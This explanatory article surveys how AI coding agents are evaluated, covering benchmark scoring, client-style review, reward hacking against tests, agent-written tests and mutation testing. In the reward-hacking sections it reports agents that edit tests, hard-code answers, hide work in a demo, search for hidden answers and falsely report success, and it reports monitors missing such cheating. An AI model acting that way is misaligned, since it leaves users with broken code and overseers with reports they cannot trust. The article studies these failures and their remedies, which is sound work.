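The maintainer marks a criterion as blocking if failing it would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

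One task, from the C++ tool jsonschema, requires the agent to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream, where LOG_WARNING also sends its text. The user sees the same warning either way, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer still made it a blocking fault, because if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new place.

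Adapting the tests to the agent's code prevents false rejections like the one over a function name in the pylint task, but it also makes the verdict depend partly on a language model. Each task's author checks for errors by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and a valid but unusual one rejected. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer false passes and false rejections than leading benchmarks in general.

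Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, describes a harder version of the benchmark, with 43% more blocking criteria and larger changes. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

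The 49.1% is the model's average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change with a blocking fault scores zero and any other change scores at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of the attempts must have had no blocking fault. If those attempts met 80% of the weighted criteria on average, they would make up about 61% of all attempts.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these scores, since it sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its new model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. When Cognition launched the benchmark, it had no plans to publish the tasks, so that models couldn't train on them. This makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria. Still, Cognition's own model did worse on version 2.0, where SWE-2's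 score fell to 23.9% and its rank fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed.

METR's reviewers read each patch, whereas FrontierCode's maintainers set criteria beforehand for a program and a language model to apply. FrontierCode's score is therefore a prediction of what maintainers would decide. Even code that maintainers do merge may be wrong, since projects later revert some of the changes they merge.

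### Judging the result as a client would

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked people standing in for the client whether they would accept an AI agent's work. The researchers collected 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, data analysis and web games. They bought most of these from freelancers as samples of past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do it and the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours.

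An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where most evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Some of the web games ran properly but had graphics that no client would pay for.

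The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how consistently evaluators would judge work that is almost good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. They did audit every piece of work that evaluators had accepted, which helps catch false passes.

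The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back for revision. The Center found that this review improved the results, and METR's agents had nothing like it.

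The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the threshold so that the judge accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did, around 3%. The judge then accepted far too much of the work from two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

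In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and deliver realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and the attractive picture came from an image generator. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right software and looking at it, which AI judges did unreliably. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose between them. But its error rates varied with the AI model being judged, so a company that checked an AI reviewer on last year's agents would not know how accurate it is on this year's.

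The 41.3% is only indirect evidence about business software. The index leaves out back-end development (work on the parts of a program that users don't see, such as the code that calculates an invoice) because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the web platform they used. It also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole job.

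Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's analysis, has since tried the newest models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the organisation. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

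## What happens when an agent works towards the tests?

When a test fails, a coding agent usually reads the error, changes the code and tries again until everything passes. Because the agent is using the tests as a target as well as a check, passing them may be weaker evidence that the code is correct.

Take the faulty discount function from earlier, which subtracted $10 for a 10% discount whatever the order total. Suppose the company adds a fourth test, in which a $200 order with 10% off should cost $180. The function returns $190, so the agent revises it:

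```
if order_total >= 200:
    amount_due = order_total - 2 * percent
else:
    amount_due = order_total - percent
```

This version passes all four tests but still charges $280 instead of $270 on a $300 order. The agent may have just fixed the case it could see, without meaning to deceive anyone. Many wrong formulas give the right charge on all four tested orders, and an agent that revises until the tests pass will stop at the first formula that passes, even if it is wrong.

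In the earlier example, a suite passed 95% of right code and 30% of wrong code. Suppose that the agent gets five tries, that it either understands a task or doesn't, and that each wrong try independently has a 30% chance of passing. An agent that misunderstands the task will eventually pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), and one that understands it will nearly always pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that the code is right by only 1.2, compared with a little over three for a single try. The share of passing code that is right falls from 88% to 74% on the easy tasks and from 14% to 6% on the hard ones.

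Real agents also read the error messages, so a later try is more likely to pass than a fresh guess, whether or not the code is correct. But agents are allowed to revise because revision also fixes some wrong code. The question is how much of the code that passes only after revision is correct.

### Code that passes only after revision

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often fixes that pass a model's own test fail the benchmark's tests, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fix and a test from the issue and the existing code, without seeing the benchmark's tests. On 229 tasks the first fix passed the model's test, but 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the benchmark's tests. The model then spent up to 15 rounds revising its work on each of the other 220 tasks. This produced 22 more fixes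 that passed the model's test, of which 14 (64%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o, the failure rates were 33% for fixes that passed at first and 59% for those that passed after revision.

In one task, Django's administration pages displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a common data format. The revised fix correctly displayed the only value in the model's test. But when data couldn't be written as JSON, the fix displayed the marker for an empty field, while the hidden test requires the data itself.

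Revision produced a net gain of only five tasks, because one of the eight correct fixes had already passed the benchmark's tests before revision, and revision broke two other fixes that had been correct. The tasks that needed revision were probably harder, which would account for some of the difference between 22% and 64%. The benchmark's tests also reject some correct code, and both models are old.

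Better tests made a large difference. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could revise its fixes using the benchmark's own tests, only 13 of the 223 fixes that passed those tests (5.8%) broke something else in the project.

### Large programs and single-feature tests

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure it on 30 large programming tasks, from a 1,500-line program that reads JSON to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature, while hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test can require all three in a single query. The specification states that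 users will combine features, and each task has a reference implementation that passes both sets of tests. The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two scores, calculated as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied by model. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden pass rates. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

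However, size is a poor predictor for any single project. The trend accounts for only 21% of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of the scatter may come from the small number of tests. The database task has 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth nine points.

Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and sometimes widened it. In one attempt to build a C compiler, which translates programs into processor instructions, an agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The surrounding search program kept this version because its visible score was higher.

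### How much of the gap is reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests. A gap does mean that something is wrong with the program, but it doesn't prove that the agent gamed the tests. A junior programmer could honestly get every feature working separately and then fail to make them work together.

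The paper's evidence points mostly to this second explanation. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the features worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together. In one such case, a database, the paper says the agent wasn't deliberately hacking. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the main obstacle were a lack of skill.

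The paper also includes another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for a different project, without using SpecBench's visible tests as a target. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points that can't come from gaming the visible tests. Nearly all the additional failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The tests that had guided its development contained only valid programs. The median gap for unsupervised agents on this task was 55 points, so missing checks for invalid programs can't explain all of that gap.

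A company that installs the program gets wrong code whether the agent cheated or couldn't do the job. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because telling an agent not to cheat won't help if it lacks the ability.

### A demo that passes in place of the product

An agent can also make every tested behaviour work without delivering what the client asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in Angular, another web framework. The result had to be a library, meaning code that other programs can call. The 222 tests click and type in a browser, so they need a demo, a small application that displays the table. Ideally, the demo contains very little code and calls the library for everything else.

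The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, nine with each of two models. In a third of the runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the others, it could run them any number of times and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of those runs included a warning to use the tests as an aid and "not as the goal".

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run | Runs where the demo did some of the library's work |
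|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without it | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without it | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The agents delivered real but incomplete libraries when they had no access to the tests. Scores were almost perfect in the runs with access, except for one in which the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. But in seven of the 12 runs with access, the demo contained its own code for sorting, selecting rows or some other tested behaviour. The library either lacked that behaviour or had a version that the demo never used. One agent reported that it had built the table's components, including sorting and selection, but it had put everything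 in a single 1,758-line demo file and built no library.

The researchers disabled parts of the library and reran the tests to confirm which code the results depended on. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change in a Claude run with identical scores made 12 of the 29 fail. They found 12 cases where the demo bypassed library code, and disabling that code didn't change the test results in any of them. A company could use the same check on its own software, since if it can disable code without failing a test, the tests haven't checked that code.

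Three runs per condition on a single task can show that this happens but not how often, which Ma and colleagues leave open. The conditions also differed in more than access to the tests. Agents without the tests didn't build a demo, so they couldn't put the library's work in one, and the researchers wrote demos for them afterwards. Access to the tests also had some benefit. In four of Claude's six runs with access, the library itself performed the four functions that the researchers audited, and all 222 tests passed, compared with 189 in the best run without access.

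### Tests that contradict the instructions

An agent's priorities are easiest to see when it can't satisfy both the instructions and the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, where the instructions imply that a function should return 2, a test might pass only if it returns 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by disobeying.

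GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong expected value, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong expected value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tested cases differently from other cases.

Stronger models generally disobeyed more often in ImpossibleBench, the opposite of the trend in SpecBench. The two benchmarks seem to measure different things. SpecBench mostly tests whether an agent can build something that works as a whole, while ImpossibleBench tests what it does when it can't pass the tests honestly. The second situation is plausible, given how many faulty tests OpenAI found in its audits. In a business, someone could change the refund policy and forget to update the old test, and an agent that prioritizes passing the test would then restore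 the old policy.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Depending on how METR treated the cheating, its estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 put Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating during training at or near the lowest of any recent model. The newest models from both companies are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

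Severe cases appear to be uncommon in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted. The 2% excludes sessions in which an agent wrongly claimed success in good faith because a test had passed.

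### Which remedies work?

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced the rate at which agents passed by disobeying their instructions to almost zero. But the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. Hiding only part of the test information was less effective. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet only whether its code had passed, eight of the 14 fixes that passed after revision were still wrong.

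Agents may also search for answers or tests that are hidden from them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models tasks in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer, mostly on the hardest problems. A company that relies on hidden tests should therefore store them where the agent can't access them. It should also save them for the final check, because an agent that gets another try after each failure can work towards the hidden tests too.

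Making the tests read-only is a milder measure. In *ImpossibleBench*, this preserved performance on the original tasks and worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, an agent can still write code that singles out the tested cases.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, grew by 25 points in the compiler task, and hardly changed in several others. They argue that such tests help an agent that could have combined the features but had no reason to, and can make things worse when the combination is too hard for it.

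Clearer instructions can greatly reduce how often an agent passes contradictory tests, but not reliably. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 passed such tests on short problems 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. On SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions only reduced its pass rate from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the task and ask for a person reduced the rate further, to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less.

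*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested a similar idea on eight newer models. Each model attempted nine hard programming problems with faulty tests, five times per problem under every condition. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded answers or changed the tests.

| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
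| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against it | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
| A written policy against it | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before, and the company could see from their reports which tests to repair. However, Gomez used only nine problems with faulty tests. He also left out six models that rarely cheated, so the 23.6% overstates the problem for models in general. On nine comparable problems with sound tests, the cheating rate was close to zero even without the policy or the tool, so repairing faulty tests may prevent much of this kind of cheating.

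A second model that monitors for cheating is less reliable on realistic tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reversed its own correct fix to satisfy a wrong test and described the result as compatibility with older code, and the monitor approved the change.

It may be easier to find the contradiction before the agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates the specification and the tests into a formal language and looks for a proof that no program could satisfy both. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the system missed 8.1% of the conflicts, compared with 39.8% when a language model was just asked whether the two conflicted. But it can only check tests against the specification, so it can't detect a test that breaks an unwritten business rule.

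## Can agents write tests that catch their own mistakes?

Benchmarks come with hidden tests, but a company that asks for a new feature usually has no tests for it yet. The coding agent often writes both the feature and its tests. If it misunderstands the business rule, it may repeat the mistake in the tests, which will then pass even though the feature is wrong.

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The agent misreads this and counts from the date of the order:

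```
return_allowed = days_between(order_date, today) <= 30
```

A customer orders a lamp on March 1, receives it on March 10 and asks to return it on April 5. That is 26 days after delivery, so the shop should accept the return, but the agent's code counts 35 days from the order date and refuses. If the agent takes the expected result from its own code, it will write a test that checks for a refusal. The test passes, and if someone later corrects the code, the test fails and makes the correction look like a regression.

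The table shows this test and three others for the same order.

| Return requested | Test expects | On the agent's code | On the right code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 5 | Refused | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| April 5 | Accepted | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| March 20 | Accepted | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| March 20 | Refused | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

### Tests that lock in a fault

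The names in the last column come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026), a study of how often models write each kind. The researchers took 145 pull requests from three open-source Python projects and planted small faults in the new code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could catch when given the correct version. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty change. The researchers gave it the original code and the faulty new code, but not the correct version, and allowed it up to six turns to make the test pass.

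| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling a function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if this error occurred.

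The instruction to make the test pass explains part of the imbalance, because a test that passes on faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The few fault-revealing tests were those the model had failed to make pass in six turns. Most such tools would have discarded them, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the study.

These percentages apply only to tests for code that already contains a fault. When the code is correct, a test that records its behavior is a useful regression test, so the share of harmful tests in a real project should be much lower. The faults were also artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it might also be better at making a test pass when told to.

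The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, putting the fault back into each new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it, which isn't surprising because the researchers kept restoring the fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. More worryingly, the projects' own tests later caught only 6% of these faults in Qiskit, 8% in pandas and 36% in SciPy.

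### Tests written without seeing the code

An earlier study suggests that a model writes better tests if it hasn't seen the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five models wrote solutions to short programming tasks. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests from the new conversation caught 25% of the faults, while tests from the original conversation caught about 14%.

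In a separate comparison, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13 percentage points on average. Giving the models only the code lowered it by just two more. Once the models could see the code, they apparently paid little attention to the description. Asking them to reason step by step, to summarise the code first or to check their tests afterward didn't solve the problem. On one of the three sets of tasks, the researchers tried vaguer descriptions, which still led to better tests than the code did.

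Tests written from the description alone caught the most faults, even though they were often the least likely to trigger the faulty behaviour. The other tests often triggered a fault but expected the wrong result, which seems to explain the difference.

In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) gave two older models test inputs that triggered real bugs in Java programs and asked for the missing assertions. With the input alone, 41% of the attempts caught the bug, meaning that they failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected code. This rose to 54% when the models also saw the surrounding buggy code. The increase need not contradict the point above, because it came from a rise in the share of attempts that compiled and so could run, from 49% to 76%. Among those that compiled, the share that caught the bug fell from about 83% to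 70%, so seeing the code may have made the models' expected values worse.

Most research tools show the model the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 methods that use language models to generate test oracles. Of these, 75% give the model the program under test, 30% a specification and 20% documentation.

Even in the better result, the tests caught only 25% of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to catch. Starting a new conversation hides the faulty code from the model, but the model may misread the same sentence again. A person who knows the rule can write the tests more independently, and an agent can also ask the user what the rule means.

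### How much do agents' tests check?

Some test files contain no assertions, so they fail only if the program crashes. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents. In 80.2% of the changes, the added lines had no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists.

The agents' tests were probably better than that figure suggests. Some of the changes were edits to existing files, which may have had good assertions elsewhere. Among new files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data also end in July 2025. The researchers' program classified assertions only by their form. It counted a bare true-or-false check as weak, even when true or false is the whole answer, as with whether a customer may return a lamp. But it also counted a comparison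 with a specific value as strong, even if the value was wrong.

Agents also use test files to explore a program. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every assertion. Printing a value can help an agent find a bug, but a print statement won't fail if the bug returns.

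Writing more tests didn't clearly help the agents solve tasks. GPT-5.2 rarely created test files unless asked, and it solved 359 of the 500 tasks either way. When Chen and colleagues told two other models not to write new tests, the models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, differences small enough to be chance, and processed 49% and 33% less text. However, the agents could still run the projects' existing tests, which a company building something new may not have.

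When agents do write assertions, they tend to choose ordinary inputs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. The tests that ran tried a missing value in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, an empty input in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. In business software, such inputs might be a customer with no address, an order with no items or a negative invoice. The tests also rarely checked the code that handles errors.

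### Can the tests tell right patches from wrong ones?

A test for a bug should at least fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether the test accepts other correct patches and rejects incorrect ones. An agent writes a test suite for each of 619 tasks, and the benchmark runs each suite on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. The projects' official tests determine which patches are correct. The researchers removed tasks whose official tests seemed too weak or too strict, and tasks where the bug was easy to reproduce.

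| Agent's model | Reproduced the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a strict measure, because one wrong verdict on any patch fails the task. If a suite judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass only about 26% of the tasks.

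The results in the other columns are more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests passed 50% of right patches and at most 11% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is right by about 4.4, compared with a little over three for the suite in the earlier example. But these tests also reject half of the right patches, so an agent that trusted them would often rewrite code that already worked. The researchers had also collected the patches beforehand. When an agent tests its own patch, the tests and the patch may share the same misreading of the task, which would make a pass weaker evidence.

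Some of the errors are matters of opinion. In one task, the web server Caddy crashed if its settings listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch they reject. It also required an error message when the list is empty, so it rejected a patch they accept. The bug report doesn't mention the order or the error message.

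Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* examines where models go wrong when looking for bugs in nearly correct solutions to programming-contest problems. Twelve models were told that each program was faulty and had to find an input that exposed the fault. On average, 86% of their inputs were valid, but only 61% of their tests exposed the fault. When the models first had to decide whether there was a fault, their success rate fell to just under 50%.

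In that benchmark, a model that found the right input could usually work out the right output too. Smaller models are much less reliable at this. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) looked at contest problems for which three accepted programs agreed on the answer. The expected outputs from two small models matched that answer only 28% and 50% of the time.

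Studies disagree about whether imperfect tests help an agent repair code. Salesforce found that models did worse on average when they had a test than when they knew only that a bug existed, because a test that missed the bug led them to change the wrong thing. In *REAgent* (2026), imperfect tests improved the results. That system works from requirements, and 23% to 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% when a model wrote tests without extra guidance. Models may also be able to learn to write better tests. *SWEPatchTest* trained a small model on examples chosen for how well the tests judged patches. The model's share of tasks with no errors roughly tripled, and it became better at fixing bugs.

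### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects small faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. These faulty copies are called mutants, and the suite detects a mutant if any test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects. Each mutant the suite misses points to a gap, which a programmer or an agent can fill with a new test.

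The agent's code for handling returns starts with two tests. One checks that the shop accepts a return on March 20, and the other checks that it refuses one on April 5. These tests detect three of the five mutants below. To catch the other two, the agent adds tests that the shop accepts a return on March 31, exactly 30 days after the order, and refuses one on April 1.

| Change to the agent's code | With two tests | With four tests |
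|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `>=` | Detected | Detected |
| `30` becomes `300` | Detected | Detected |
| `<=` becomes `<` | Missed | Detected |
| `30` becomes `31` | Missed | Detected |
| `order_date` becomes `delivery_date` | Detected | Detected |

The mutation score has risen from 60% to 100%, but the code still breaks the shop's rule. The last mutant is the correct program, and rejecting it counts toward the suite's score. Mutation testing uses the current code as the standard, so it shows whether the tests would detect a change, but not whether the code does what the company wants.

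Mutation testing is still useful for catching ordinary programming errors. Google shows its programmers surviving mutants when they review a change. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at the company. For 70% of them, the tests that came with the fix also caught a mutant that the older tests had missed. A programmer who had written a test for that mutant might have caught the bug. The older tests already ran the affected code, so a tool that only measures which lines the tests run would have given no warning.

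The researchers inspected 50 of the remaining bugs and found 23 that no obvious kind of mutation would imitate. Petrović and colleagues say bugs in higher-level specifications are outside the scope of mutation testing, because it can help show whether an algorithm is correctly implemented "but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

Meta uses language models to write both the mutants and the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a real privacy bug. A model creates a mutant by writing a similar bug into another part of the code, and the system runs the existing tests on it. If they all pass, the model checks whether the mutant behaves differently from the original. If it does, the model writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

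In about two months, the system processed 10,795 classes (units of code) and produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. The model classified about half of them as behaving differently from the original, and the system produced 571 new tests. In trials on WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 ran no previously untested lines of code, so a tool that only looked for such lines would have discarded them.

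These tests protect against regressions. The model's instructions describe the original code as correct, so if that code already breaks a privacy rule, the new tests may check that it keeps doing so.

### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta has also used generated tests to look for faults in new changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Such a failure means the change altered the program's behaviour, which the engineer may or may not have intended.

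In the more successful of two methods, a model reads the change along with its title and summary, infers what the engineer was trying to do and lists ways the change could go wrong. For each risk, it writes a mutant of the old code and a test that catches the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the change itself. This produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% for the other method, which assumed the change was faulty.

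Most of the failures were false alarms. Automated filters removed many of them, and the researchers then asked engineers about 41 of the rest. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Meta had chosen changes that looked risky, so the proportion of real bugs might be lower elsewhere.

The engineer is the oracle here, since they know whether the new behaviour is intentional. The generated test makes this easier to judge by isolating one specific difference. But the method can only find regressions, because each test has to pass on the old version. If the shop is introducing its first return policy, there is no earlier behaviour to compare with the agent's code.

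## What do unnoticed mistakes do to later work?

Companies change their business software for years, and each change builds on earlier ones. Suppose nobody notices that the shop's agent counts the 30-day return period from the order date. When the shop later wants the last return date printed on receipts, an agent may reuse the same calculation and print the wrong date. Most of the benchmarks described so far can't detect this, because they start every task from code that people wrote and grade the result once.

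### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests what happens when an agent works through a long series of requests and nobody tells it about its mistakes. The two Amazon researchers built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, and each request is for a change that the project's developers once made. The agent gets a written specification and the code it left after the previous request, but it doesn't remember the earlier conversations. When it reports that it has finished, hidden tests check the new behaviour and any earlier behaviour that should still work. The agent never sees the test results, and the next request follows even if the tests fail.

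Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after the last request. On average, the models completed 51% of chains, but only 39% without failing a request or breaking something along the way. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | Complete at the end | Complete with no mistake on the way | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
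| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The models do much better on single requests, completing about 95% of them when they start from code that has passed all its tests. But if an agent has a 95% chance of getting each request right, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To complete 90% of these 20-request chains without a mistake, it would need to get about 99.5% of requests right.

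The results fit this arithmetic well. The chance of a first mistake stayed roughly constant throughout the chain, at 3% to 6% per request depending on the model. Compounding each model's rate over 20 requests predicts the share of its chains that had no mistakes to within three percentage points.

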